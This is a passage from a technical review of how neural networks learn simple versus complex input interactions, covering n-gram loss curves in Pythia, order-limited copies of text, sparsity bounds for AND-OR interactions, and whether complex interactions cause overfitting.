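In text, the frequencies of word combinations correspond to means and covariances. Suppose one variable is 1 when the first word is "pear", another is 1 when the third word is "apple", and each is 0 otherwise. The average of their product is the fraction of texts with both words in those positions. Belrose and colleagues prove that all such frequencies are moments (average products) of the encoded text, so the frequency of a pair is a second-order statistic.

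One experiment tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints, on artificial text generated from the token frequencies in its training data. Each token is independent of the others in unigram text and depends only on the previous token in bigram text. The models' loss on both kinds of text reached a minimum between training steps 64 and 256, first on unigram text and then on bigram text. The loss then rose until about step 1,024, presumably because the models had begun to predict tokens from longer patterns that the artificial text lacked.

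After that the loss fell again, though in the smaller models it later seemed to rise once more. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model learns the statistics of a text from its earlier part. In the largest model, the loss on bigram text declined along the sequence only after step 8,000, so in-context learning may not explain how the second fall began. Either way, a low loss late in training does not mean the model has returned to predicting from word pairs.

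These tests cover only adjacent tokens, because tables of more distant pairs would need too much memory. In "not very good", the pair "not" and "good" would not count as a bigram. The order of an n-gram also counts the token to be predicted. A bigram prediction therefore depends on only one input token, and it would be an effect of order 1 in a masking study.

The losses do not show how a model makes these predictions. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, cites more direct evidence from Chang and Bergen, who reported in 2025 that language models form a bigram subnetwork early in training.

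### Building text with interactions up to a set order

Frequency tables soon become unmanageable, since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10¹⁶ four-token sequences. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead built models that can represent interactions only up to a chosen order, and used them to generate the copies.

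Each of these models predicts a masked token from the rest of the passage. In a single layer of what they call factored attention, every other token adds a fixed amount to the score of each candidate, depending on its identity and position. Only two tokens interact, the candidate and one other. To allow more, the model squares the output of one layer before passing it to the next. Since (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², the candidate's score can now depend on the product of two other tokens. Each further layer doubles the number, so n layers allow 2ⁿ⁻¹ input tokens to interact, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens with the candidate. (An appendix gives n + 1, but the algebra supports the larger number.)

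Rende and colleagues trained models with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then used each model to rewrite 620 real passages of 128 tokens. The procedure masks one token at a time, draws a replacement from the model's prediction, and accepts or rejects it according to a score for the whole passage. After 20 rounds, the two-layer model produced phrases such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball."

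Finally, they trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-style network on the real stories and measured its loss on each copy. The curves fell together until about step 6,000 and then separated:

| Source of the copy | Most tokens in one interaction | Of these, input tokens | Loss on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 3 | 2 | Almost flat after 10,000 steps |
| Four layers | 9 | 8 | Almost flat after 30,000 steps |
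| Six layers | 33 | 32 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |
| Ordinary BERT | No set limit | No set limit | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

The same separation appeared with Wikipedia articles and with a small GPT-style network that predicted the next token. In that network, the loss on the low-order copies levelled off within 500 steps, while the loss on the higher-order copies kept falling.

A flat curve means that further training no longer helps with text of that kind, though the network may not have learned every low-order pattern. The continuing fall on the six-layer copy doesn't show that the network is learning interactions among 33 tokens, because that copy also contains interactions of every lower order. The deeper models also predict real text better, so their copies may contain more accurate low-order patterns as well as additional high-order ones.

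The limits on interaction order are probably approximate. Rende and colleagues normalized the values inside the models to keep training stable. This typically divides the values by a quantity that depends on the tokens, which can create interactions beyond the intended order. The copies may also retain traces of the real passages they started from. Continuing to 70 rounds hardly changed the losses, which is evidence against large traces, though Rende and colleagues acknowledge that some could remain.

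A test on artificial sequences, generated by a formula containing only four-way products, avoids the rewriting step. As a three-layer factored model learned these sequences, its loss plateaued first at the level of the best pairwise approximation, then at the level of the best three-way approximation, before it reached the four-way solution. The early pairwise patterns temporarily stood in for the four-way rule, much as pairwise AND effects can while a network learns the dog's snout.

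### How the copies compare with masking

Tests with the copies involve no AND-OR search or salience threshold and come from different research groups than the masking studies, so they provide separate evidence that complex patterns become useful later in training. However, they do not confirm the first of the two phases, in which an untrained network's complex interactions fade. Those interactions are random and do not improve predictions on real data or on any copy, so their disappearance would barely affect the test results.

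The two kinds of study also differ in which interactions they count as simple. With ten variables, a masking study can measure interactions up to order 10, while the four-layer copy already allows eight input tokens to interact. The loss on a copy is averaged over many texts, so it can fall because the network has learned about "not good" or about thousands of other phrases. It can't show which interaction determines the output for a given sentence, so two networks could have identical losses on every copy while using different word pairs.

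### Why pairwise patterns might come first

In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found a similar sequence in networks that learn to remove noise from images. For about the first 1,000 steps, a network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs did equally well on real images and on samples from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances. After that, it did better on the real images.

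One explanation for the delay comes from a simplified dataset of d variables with two special directions. The data vary more along the first direction than along others, which is visible in the covariances. The second direction has the usual variance, but the data along it are not normally distributed, so only higher-order statistics reveal it. A single neuron needs slightly more than d examples to find the first direction and at least about d³ to find the second. For 1,024 pixels, d³ is about a billion, far more examples than the real network's early progress would suggest are needed.

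The gap shrinks if data points' positions along the two directions are correlated. A neuron whose starting weights have matching signs on the two directions can then find both from slightly more than d examples. As in the staircase functions, a simple pattern helps the network find a complex one. Bardone and colleagues think their theory overestimates the delay in real images because it completely isolates the higher-order patterns.

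If networks depend on simple patterns at first, removing those patterns should slow their learning. Quirke and Belrose edited CIFAR-10 so that all classes had the same means, or the same means and covariances, and trained networks on the edited images. The table gives the area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data, so higher numbers mean slower learning.

| Network | Original images | Equal means | Equal means and covariances |
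|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

Equalizing the class means slowed learning in every network, though the difference for ConvNeXt is within the variation between runs. Equalizing the covariances slowed the two simpler networks further but made ConvNeXt learn much faster than on the original images. This reversal is caused by the editing method, which transforms each class differently and so changes the possible range of pixel values in a way that identifies the class. In the main experiments, ConvNeXt and Swin learned slowly on these images for about 16 epochs before their loss dropped sharply, which fits the idea that higher-order clues take longer to find. Two gentler methods that leave no such clue had smaller and less consistent effects, so the evidence is firmer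 for means than for covariances.

The training method also affects the order in which patterns are learned. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that the preference for simple patterns is weaker under sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. In the paper's analysis of transformers, this method learns the directions of the data's covariance more evenly than ordinary gradient descent.

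*Position* raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that they learn low-order patterns early only because those happen to be frequent in the data. Frequency and order are hard to separate in text, because a particular combination of five words can never occur more often than any pair within it. Copies of the data that preserve natural frequencies cannot settle the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, argues that the strongest evidence about the role of data would come from controlled changes to the training data, which researchers rarely make at realistic scale because of the cost. To separate frequency from order, researchers could make some complex patterns common and some simple ones rare, then check which the network learns first.

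## Why trained networks end up with few strong interactions

The order in which interactions form does not determine how many end up strong, since a network could learn simple interactions first and then hundreds of complex ones. Quanshi Zhang's group has tried to prove that strong interactions must be rare in any network whose average output responds to masking in a regular way.

### How few there are

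The August 2026 count by Zhang and colleagues is still the broadest. They found averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input, out of 2,048 possible effects. The count covers VGG-16 and three ResNets on 1,000 photographs, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and the scan classifier PointNet on 100 motorbikes. PointNet was tested with nine variables, so it had only 1,024 possible effects. Larger models were about as sparse as smaller ones.

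Earlier counts are similar. Li and Zhang (2023) found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, and *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) gives averages of 21.8 for handwritten digits and 45.6 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The counts agree only roughly because the rules for which interactions count as salient differ.

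In the 2026 study, the 100 strongest interactions match the outputs with an R² of 0.997, which means the standard deviation of the errors is about 5% of the standard deviation of the outputs. The match includes a constant that removes the average error.

### How much of the sparsity comes from the search

The AND-OR search favours small totals, so it would find a fairly sparse description of almost anything. With ten variables, 1,024 non-zero effects are always enough to reach the smallest total, even when the outputs are random. Getting down to 79 or fewer requires some regularity in the outputs. For comparison, the 100 largest Walsh coefficients of 1,024 random outputs would account for only about 43% of their variance. Choosing from 2,048 effects would raise that figure, but not close to 99.7%.

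In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) also found sparsity without OR effects. In three language models, they counted about 29 to 51 salient AND effects out of 1,024. However, their method could correct each output by up to 4% of the total change in output between the fully masked and the complete input, and it chose the corrections that made the effects sparsest. Corrections of that size can shift a ten-variable effect by about 40 times that change. Repeating the count without corrections, and on outputs shuffled among the masks, would show how much of the sparsity comes from the network.

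### What average outputs reveal

Both attempts at a proof use only average outputs. Let v̄(m) be the average output over all masked inputs with exactly m of the n variables visible, measured from the output for the fully masked input. Let A_k be the sum of all AND effects of order k, with their signs. A set of k variables lies inside a random set of m visible ones with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

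v̄(m) = Σ A_k · C(m,k)/C(n,k)

With five of ten variables visible, the average contains half of the total for single variables, 22% of the total for pairs and 1/252 of the total for sets of five. One can also work backwards from the averages:

A₁ = n · [v̄(1) − v̄(0)]
A₂ = C(n,2) · [v̄(2) − 2v̄(1) + v̄(0)]

Higher orders follow the same pattern, using third differences, fourth differences and so on. If the average output rises in a straight line as more variables become visible, every total above order 1 is zero. If the curve bends only slightly at the start, the total for pairs is small.

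A small total can come from many strong interactions whose positive and negative effects cancel. The cancellation coefficient η is the sum of the absolute totals divided by the sum of the absolute effects, so it is 1 when nothing cancels within any order and 0 when everything does. Dividing the sum of the absolute totals by η gives the sum of the absolute effects, and dividing that by the salience threshold gives an upper limit on the number of salient interactions. For example, if the absolute effects add up to 2 and the threshold is 0.02, at most 100 interactions are salient.

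### The 2023 theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues assume three things about a network and an input:

1. No interaction above some maximum order has any effect.
2. The average output never falls as more variables become visible.
3. The average output with m′ variables visible is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with any larger number m.

If p is 1, half of the variables must produce at least half of the full average output, and if p is 2, at least a quarter. In the three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. By the theorem, the total for each order grows roughly as n^(p+δ), where n is the number of variables and δ is a correction. For a fixed p + δ, this total grows far more slowly than the number of possible interactions.

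The first assumption can account for most of the sparsity or almost none of it, depending on the maximum order. With ten variables and a maximum order of 3, at most 175 of the 1,023 non-empty sets could have an effect, so the network would be fairly sparse by assumption. The experiments used a maximum of 9, which excludes only the set of all ten variables.

The correction δ is a more serious weakness, because its upper limit can become large when contributions from different orders nearly cancel. Even very small irregularities in the averages can permit very large totals. For example, suppose that v̄(m) is m/10 for even m and 0.01 higher for odd m, except that v̄(5) is about 0.49. This curve rises at every step, p is about 1.1, and the order-10 total is zero, so all three assumptions hold. Yet the order-5 total is about 35, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.5, while the full output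 is 1.

This may help explain why Ren and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the two phases, restate the theorem with an exponent of 1.9 to 2.2 instead of 0.9 to 1.5. The later range may include a correction like δ, but they describe it only as an empirical measure of the network's smoothness. Neither range shows how the number of salient interactions actually grows. Showing that would require counts for the same network with, say, 8, 12 and 16 variables.

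The 2023 experiments do allow a limited test of whether the second assumption matters, because some sentences violated it:

| Model | Sentences that satisfy it | Salient effects in these | Salient effects in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 85% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila, 7 billion | 87% | 30 | 66 |

Sentences with a steadily rising average had fewer salient effects in every model, which fits the theory. But the other sentences also had few, at most 8% of the possible effects on average, so a rising average can't be the whole explanation. The counts also varied widely from sentence to sentence. Ren, Gao and colleagues had discarded sentences for which the model predicted an uninformative word such as "the", or for which the complete input raised the output too little. Those exclusions probably increased the share of sentences with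 a rising average.

Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some functions have dense interactions. Examples are a periodic function of the sum of the inputs, parity, and an OR among many variables, such as many blue patches that each indicate sky. The OR is a single effect if the description includes OR effects, and parity is a single term in the Walsh basis. The researchers trained a small network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones, and p rose to between 9.9 and 19.7. The network was perfectly accurate on its 1,000 random training sequences, but this does not show that it had learned the rule, because only 1,024 such sequences exist and 1,000 random draws would include about 62% of them. They do not report how many interactions the network had.

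### The 2026 criteria and their bound

The newer argument by Zhang and colleagues drops the limit on order and requires the average output to rise smoothly as more variables become visible. If v̄(m) is the average output with m variables visible, smoothness means that the second difference, v̄(m+2) − 2v̄(m+1) + v̄(m), never exceeds C/n in size for some constant C. Each newly visible variable must therefore add about as much on average as the one before. The argument also covers AND and OR effects together, a case that *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* had noted was unproven.

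The most useful change is to require the interactions to match each output only to within a tolerance, ε, so they don't have to reproduce small variations. The uneven curve in the earlier example stays within about 0.01 of a straight line. With a tolerance of 0.02, the line fits the curve at every point, and the huge order-5 total is no longer necessary.

Let M be the smallest possible sum of absolute totals, over all orders and both kinds of effect, that matches the average outputs to within ε. The upper limit on the number of interactions stronger than ε is then

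U = M/(η · ε)

The simplest case is an average output that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Single-variable effects that add up to 1 match it exactly, so M is about 1. (With a tolerance of 0.02, they need only add up to 0.98.) For ten variables and ε = 0.02, the bound depends on η as follows:

| η | Source of the value | Bound, out of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cancellation | 50 |
| 0.376 | Average for the language models | 133 |
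| 0.247 | Average for the image classifiers | 202 |
| 0.1 | Exceeded by about 97% of language-model inputs and 87% of image inputs | 500 |

These limits are well below 2,048, but they are loose. The bound cannot fall much below 50 for a full output of 1, because the totals must add up to almost the full output. It therefore cannot explain why some models average only about ten salient interactions.

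Less regular curves give weaker bounds. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 curves that met the criteria for each combination of n, C and ε, and calculated M for each. They report that the 95th percentile of M was at most 7.8 in one group of settings and 108.5 in another. With η = 0.376 and ε = 0.02, an M of 7.8 gives a bound of about 1,040, half of the possible effects for ten variables. An M of 108.5 gives a bound of about 14,400, which is more than the total number of possible effects for ten variables but less than 1% of the two million possible for twenty.

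Zhang and colleagues treat M as a practical estimate of sparsity and compare M itself with the number of possible interactions. This makes the result look much stronger, because the actual bound is 133 times as large as M for these values of η and ε. The generated curves also may not resemble those of real networks. Calculating M from each network's own average outputs would be more informative.

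They report that both criteria hold for most inputs. For the image classifiers, they tested the criteria with 13 variables that cover the whole grid, but counted interactions among ten blocks with the rest left visible. A smooth response in the test therefore does not guarantee a smooth response in the setup used to count interactions.

### What the averages cannot explain

The criteria limit M but not how much positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose that ten single-variable effects add up to 1, and that all 252 sets of five variables also have effects, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. These 252 effects cancel in the averages, so the average output still rises in a straight line and M is still about 1. But the AND description contains at least 252 salient effects. They show up only in η, which falls to 1/26.2, or about 0.04, and raises the bound to about 1,300.

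Proving sparsity therefore requires explaining why η is not small. Zhang and colleagues measure η but do not derive it. Measuring it requires summing the absolute values of all the effects, so anyone who can calculate η for an input can also count that input's salient interactions directly.

A high η may result from sparsity, because a few effects cancel less completely than many. If all effects were independent random numbers of the same typical size, η would average about 0.09 for ten variables. The measured averages of 0.376 and 0.247 are clearly higher, which is some evidence against dense random interactions. But a network with only a few effects of random sign could also have an η of 0.3 or 0.4, so the measured values are not enough to identify the cause.

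The criteria are not necessary for sparsity either. A network that outputs 1 only when all ten variables are visible, and 0 otherwise, has a single interaction. It would still fail the smoothness criterion, because its average output stays at 0 until the last variable appears and then jumps to 1.

### What training might contribute

The proofs describe a network at one moment and don't cover training. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task. They argue that a network that has to handle partly hidden objects or incomplete text will respond smoothly to masking, whatever its architecture. This response would have to develop during training, since there is no reason to expect an untrained network's confidence to rise as more of a dog becomes visible.

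No published study appears to have counted salient AND and OR interactions at initialization and throughout training, or to have tested the two criteria over the same period. Ren and colleagues tracked each order's share of the total strength, but two networks with identical shares can have very different numbers of interactions. The 2022 study of spectral regularization found that Walsh spectra became sparser during training, but a function can be sparse in the Walsh basis and still have many AND and OR interactions.

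The claim that training creates sparsity by making average outputs rise smoothly is therefore an inference, not an established result. The earlier example of an untrained network whose masked outputs are independent noise shows how smoothness and sparsity could appear together. Before training, the averages for intermediate numbers of visible variables are nearly equal because each combines many outputs, but the fully masked and complete inputs have only one output each. The curve of average outputs therefore tends to jump at both ends and stay almost flat in between, which is not smooth relative to its total change. With a salience threshold of 2% of the average total change, nearly all of the 1,023 AND effects would be salient.

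Once training adds ten single-variable effects of 1, the average output rises almost in a straight line to 10, and the old noise falls below the higher salience threshold. Both criteria now hold, and only ten effects are salient. In this example, smoothness and sparsity both result from a few large effects that outgrow the noise, and neither property causes the other.

Later training could partly reverse this change. If complex interactions strengthen as the network overfits, the number of salient interactions should rise again. The fine-tuning study found that late interactions largely cancel each other out, so the average output might remain smooth while η falls and the bound becomes looser. The criteria would then still hold even as the network became less sparse.

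Researchers could check this by recording four quantities at each checkpoint: the number of salient interactions under a fixed and a relative threshold, the curve of average outputs, M and η. If smoothness causes sparsity, the curve should become regular before or at the same time as the count falls, and inputs with smoother curves should have fewer interactions at the same checkpoint. Researchers can estimate the curve with relatively few runs of the network by sampling some masks of each size, as Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest. For thirty variables, 100 masks of each size would take about 3,000 runs instead of a billion, so researchers could track the criteria on inputs with far too many variables for a complete count.

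## Whether late, complex interactions cause overfitting

Complex interactions tend to strengthen at about the time the gap between training and test loss widens, and several papers from Quanshi Zhang's group conclude that they cause overfitting. That conclusion could mean that complex interactions carry over to new data less well than simple ones, that memorizing training examples creates them, or that they make predictions on new data worse. There is reasonable evidence that memorization creates complex interactions and some evidence that they carry over less well, but very little evidence that they make predictions worse.

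### Average effects on training and test inputs

In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared a network's interactions on training and test inputs. For each category, they averaged the effect of every set of variables over the training inputs and again over the test inputs. They measured the similarity between the two lists as shared strength divided by total strength, the same score Liu and colleagues used. This similarity fell as the order of the interactions rose, both in networks for tabular data and in classifiers of handwritten digits.

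Noise can lower the similarity even without overfitting. If the averages at some order were just independent noise of equal size in both lists, the similarity would be about 0.17, however well the network generalized. Measurement noise is greatest for complex interactions, so their similarity would fall furthest towards this level. Comparing two halves of the test inputs would show how much of the decline occurs without training inputs.

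Images pose another problem because the method identifies patches by position. If a dog's nose is in a different patch in each photograph, an interaction among nose, tongue and cheek involves a different set of variables each time. The more features an interaction involves, the less likely they are to all fall in the same patches in another image.

He and colleagues objected in 2025 that this method is an inefficient way to judge a particular interaction, since one would have to search for it across many test inputs. They also say that the claim that complex interactions generalize poorly still needs a more rigorous theoretical justification, although the two papers share an author. Zhou and colleagues had offered a derivation, but like the one by Liu and colleagues, it concerns sensitivity to random noise in an input, which differs from failing on new examples.

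### Training on wrong labels

In their strongest experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied how much the networks had to memorize by training three image classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. With more wrong labels, complex interactions became stronger relative to the total change in output between masked and complete inputs, and single-variable effects took longer to approach their final values.

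Memorization plausibly produces complex interactions because they affect few inputs. To fit one mislabelled cat, a network has to respond to that photograph without changing its answer for other cats. If each of ten features appears independently in half of the photographs, an interaction that needs one feature affects half of the photographs, while one that needs all ten affects about one in a thousand.

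The experiment is good evidence that forcing a network to memorize wrong labels strengthens complex interactions, but it doesn't show that complex interactions also come from memorization when the labels are correct. The averages cover the training images in general, so we can't tell from them whether the additional interactions occur mainly on the mislabelled ones.

### Which inputs acquire complex interactions

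Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* that complex interactions grow during overfitting on only some inputs, which they call confusing samples, and that the positive and negative effects of these interactions largely cancel. On most other inputs, the network continues to rely on simple interactions.

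The paper compared confusing samples with hard ones, the images with the highest average loss during training. In each dataset, 27 images were given a wrong label to make hard images easier to find. Hard images tended to have many complex interactions that cancelled each other out, which fits the label-noise results. But some hard images had few interactions of any kind, and the networks classified some confusing samples confidently because these also had many simple effects.

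Two networks with similar accuracy often had different confusing samples. To find out why, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues copied the early layers of trained networks into new ones. They then calculated the strength-weighted average order of the interactions on each test input and compared the results between pairs of networks.

| Early layers | What else differed | Confusing samples |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Nothing | Mostly different |
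| Same | Training examples | More alike |
| Same | Starting parameters of later layers | Similar |
| Same | Architecture of later layers | Similar |

The early layers were the first nine convolutional layers in a 56-layer ResNet and the first transformer block in a small BERT model. In a further test on CIFAR-10, two networks that shared only the first layer had similar confusing samples, even though they had trained on different images. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the random parameters of early layers determine which samples are confusing.

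The measurement may exaggerate the role of the early layers. The input variables in these experiments were patches of the feature map that the early layers produce, not patches of the original image. Two networks with the same early layers therefore have the same or nearly the same variables, and this alone might make their interactions agree more than those of networks with different early layers. Masking the original images would be a fairer comparison. The copied layers also came from trained networks, so they contained learned features as well as traces of their random initialization. Most of the experiments also used adversarial training, which trains networks on slightly altered inputs designed to mislead them, so ordinary training might give different results.

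The disagreement between networks matters even without the explanation based on early layers, because an interaction present in one network and absent from another could result from a different random initialization rather than different training data.

### Comparing networks trained on different data

In their three-phase study, He and colleagues count an interaction as generalizable if a second network, trained on the test samples, shares it. This test avoids the problem of moving patches because both networks receive the same image.

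In an August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half and trained a VGG-16 network on each half. The two networks shared over 70% of the strength of single-variable effects, but only 32.75% of the strength of order-6 interactions. Across all orders, they shared 42.7% of the strength of positive interactions, which favour the correct category, and 31.6% of the strength of negative ones.

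As in the fine-tuning study, chance matches could explain part of the difference between orders. But if each network had ten salient AND effects among the 210 sets of six variables, with sets and signs chosen at random, only about 2% would match. About a third of the strength of the order 6 interactions also appeared in a network trained on none of the same images, which looks high by comparison and is hard to explain if complex interactions are all memorized. However, Zhang and colleagues used a joint extraction method that favours agreement between networks, so the chance level in their experiment could be higher than 2%. Applying the method to shuffled outputs would show how much higher.

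The remaining two-thirds are not necessarily overfitted either. The networks' interactions could also differ because of their random starting parameters and the ambiguity of the AND-OR search. A useful control would be to train a third network on the same images as the first, but from a different random start. If the first and third networks also shared only a third of their interaction strength at order 6, the difference in training images would explain little of the low overlap.

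Zhang and colleagues' comparison of finished language models gives some reason to expect this. In both pairs they tested, the two models agreed most on simple interactions (orders 1 and 2), even though the comparison didn't involve a split between training and test data and wasn't designed to detect overfitting.

He and colleagues tried several comparison networks, counting an interaction as generalizable if any of them had it. This reduces the risk of missing a real interaction but allows more chance matches. If each network has a 10% probability of matching by chance, the probability that at least one of five does is 41%. They acknowledge that an interaction found in only one comparison network may not be truly generalizable.

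Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that the strength of generalizable interactions declines steadily with order, while that of non-generalizable interactions peaks at the middle orders. They subtracted each order's strength at the end of the early phase from its strength during overfitting, and the differences peaked at the middle orders. They report the same shape for the new interactions that appeared after they injected non-generalizable features into a trained network. However, noise in the outputs could also produce this peak, as in untrained networks. A distribution over orders also can't show whether any particular five-variable interaction is useful.

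### Interactions that recur across inputs

Researchers can also look for general patterns by checking whether the same interactions appear on many inputs of one category. Zhang and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses, using 50 faces from the CelebA dataset, and the scan classifier PointNet, using 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet. They divided each face or motorbike into nine named parts, so a variable such as "nose" or "front wheel" had the same meaning for every input.

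They then listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient for each network. On average, the list covered 83.0% of the salient interactions for a face and 68.7% for a motorbike. Nine parts allow about a thousand AND and OR interactions, so these networks reuse many interactions from one input to the next.

These figures are only weak evidence about overfitting. Zhang and colleagues describe a single set of inputs for each network, which they apparently used both to make the list and to test it. The measure does not require an interaction to have the same sign each time, and they do not break down the results by order. An interaction can also recur throughout a dataset and still be misleading. If most of the faces with glasses had been photographed in the same office, an interaction based on that office's lighting could be common without helping to detect glasses elsewhere.

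### Deleting the unshared interactions

The most direct argument that unshared interactions cause overfitting comes from an experiment by He and colleagues. They subtracted the effects of all salient interactions that the comparison network did not share from a network's log odds, then recalculated the training and test losses. In an invented example with one training image and one test image, the calculation goes as follows:

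| | Shared effects | Unshared effects | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Test image | 1 | 2 and −2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The gap between training and test loss vanishes, but only because the network now does worse on the training image. He et al. report a less extreme version of this pattern in experiments on nine pairings of model and dataset. The models included image classifiers, BERT models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Deleting the unshared interactions significantly narrowed the gap, mainly by raising the training loss, while the test loss barely changed. They conclude that these interactions were "the fundamental cause for overfitting".

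The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the unshared interactions account for much of the network's advantage on its training examples. A network can memorize an example without getting worse at anything else, and there is little sign that these interactions harm its predictions on new examples. If they did, deleting them should have lowered the test loss.

The experiment also does not test whether the interactions' complexity causes overfitting. Since the interaction effects add up to the network's output, any difference between its training and test scores must appear in some of them. He and colleagues deleted unshared interactions of every order together. Deleting the simple and complex ones separately would show which contribute more to the gap.

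The procedure is also partly circular, because the comparison network was trained on the test samples. It learned the correct answers for those samples, so its effects on them tend to favour the correct category. An effect in the original network is more likely to find a match on a test sample if it also favours the correct category. The procedure therefore tends to keep effects that are useful on the test samples and delete harmful ones, which helps keep the test loss low. On training samples, it deletes whatever the original network memorized, because the comparison network lacks it. This choice of what to delete causes part of the narrowing. Training the comparison network on a third set of examples, and measuring test loss on samples that neither network was trained on, would remove this bias.

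Lower confidence can also narrow the gap between training and test loss by itself. Suppose a network gives the correct class log odds of 6 for every training image, 3 for half of the test images and −1 for the other half. Halving all these values halves every interaction alike, yet reduces the gap from 0.68 to 0.54. Researchers could measure this effect by deleting randomly chosen interactions with the same total strength as the unshared ones.

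### When the correct rule is complex

Sometimes a network needs a complex interaction to generalize. For example, a six-digit combination lock opens only if all six digits are right. To predict whether it will open, a network needs an interaction of order 6, because simpler interactions would give wrong answers for some combinations.

Zhou and colleagues trained a five-layer network on ten binary inputs, with a target of 1 when every variable in a chosen set was present and 0 otherwise. When the set was small, the network usually learned the interaction among its variables directly. When the set was large, the network learned simpler interactions first, then more complex ones, and gradually lost the mistaken simple ones. Zhou and colleagues call this a detour and offer it as a reason complex interactions are less likely to generalize.

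The result fits the opposite conclusion better, because the late, complex interaction was correct and the early, simple ones were errors. The network also trained on all 1,024 possible inputs, so there were no new inputs on which it could fail. A simple explanation for its slow progress is that it gained little by learning the rule. A nine-variable target is 1 for only two of the 1,024 inputs, so a network that always outputs 0 already has a mean squared error of just 0.002.

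In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments with repeated examples, the network memorized the examples first. The loss gap therefore opened before the network had fully learned the correct complex interaction, and learning the interaction closed the gap. According to a summary in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), *A scalable Walsh-Hadamard regularizer*, by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), reports that networks are biased toward low-degree Walsh coefficients and that this bias makes them generalize worse on functions of binary variables.

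Whether a complex interaction is likely to reflect memorization therefore depends on the task. A photograph of a dog usually contains several clues that are each informative alone, so a network that needs six patches at once may be responding to a peculiarity of that photograph. In logic or arithmetic, changing one symbol can reverse the answer, and the correct rule may depend on every symbol. Repeating the label-noise experiment on a task with a known complex rule would help separate complexity from memorization, because correct and memorized interactions could both be of high order.

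### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before overfitting makes a network worse. He and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that interactions could identify the right moment, but do not test this. They would need to show that networks stopped this way perform better on new data, or that the method finds an equally good stopping point with fewer resources. In their August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues are also more cautious about whether complex interactions cause overfitting, describing only "a strong association" between the two.

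The usual method is to set aside some labelled examples and stop training when the loss on them no longer improves. This takes little computation and directly measures performance on new data. The comparison-model test also needs labelled examples that the original network has not seen, plus a second trained network and about a thousand masked versions of each input tested. Stopping as soon as complex interactions begin to grow would be simpler, but it could end training while test accuracy is still rising.

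A signal based on interactions for when to stop training would be most useful if it needed no held-out examples. The average order of a network's interactions on its training inputs is one candidate. Researchers could stop some networks when this average starts to rise and others when the loss on held-out examples stops improving, then compare their accuracy on a separate test set. The comparison should include tasks with complex rules, where a rising average order could mean that the network has only begun to learn the right answer.

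## Changing the training to change which interactions form

Complex interactions and overfitting could appear together without either causing the other. Researchers can test whether the interactions cause overfitting by training networks in ways that suppress or encourage complex interactions, then checking whether performance on new data changes. In experiments so far, suppressing them has tended to improve that performance when the true rule is simple and worsen it when the rule is complex.

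### Dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen values in a network to zero at each training step. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) shows that this weakens interactions more when they involve more inputs. If dropout removes each input independently with probability p, a product of k inputs stays intact only when all k remain, which has probability (1 − p)^k. On average, the product therefore shrinks to (1 − p)^k times its original value.

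For any function, the same is true of AND effects measured with a baseline of 0. The average output is the sum of (1 − p)^|S| · AND(S) over all sets S. An OR effect among k inputs needs only one of them to remain, so it survives with probability 1 − p^k. The table uses p = 0.5 and a network with 25 inputs.

| Order k | AND effects that survive | OR effects that survive | Possible sets | Sets × AND survival |
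|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 300 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 2,300 | 287.5 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% | 12,650 | 790.6 |

(Lengerich and colleagues give 12.5% for a product of four inputs, but their formula gives 6.25%.) They argue that the falling survival rate effectively cancels the growing number of possible interactions. At p = 0.5, however, the last column keeps rising until order 8. With 25 inputs, p would have to exceed about 92% for fewer pairs than single inputs to survive on average. Dropout therefore reduces the numerical advantage of complex interactions but does not remove it.

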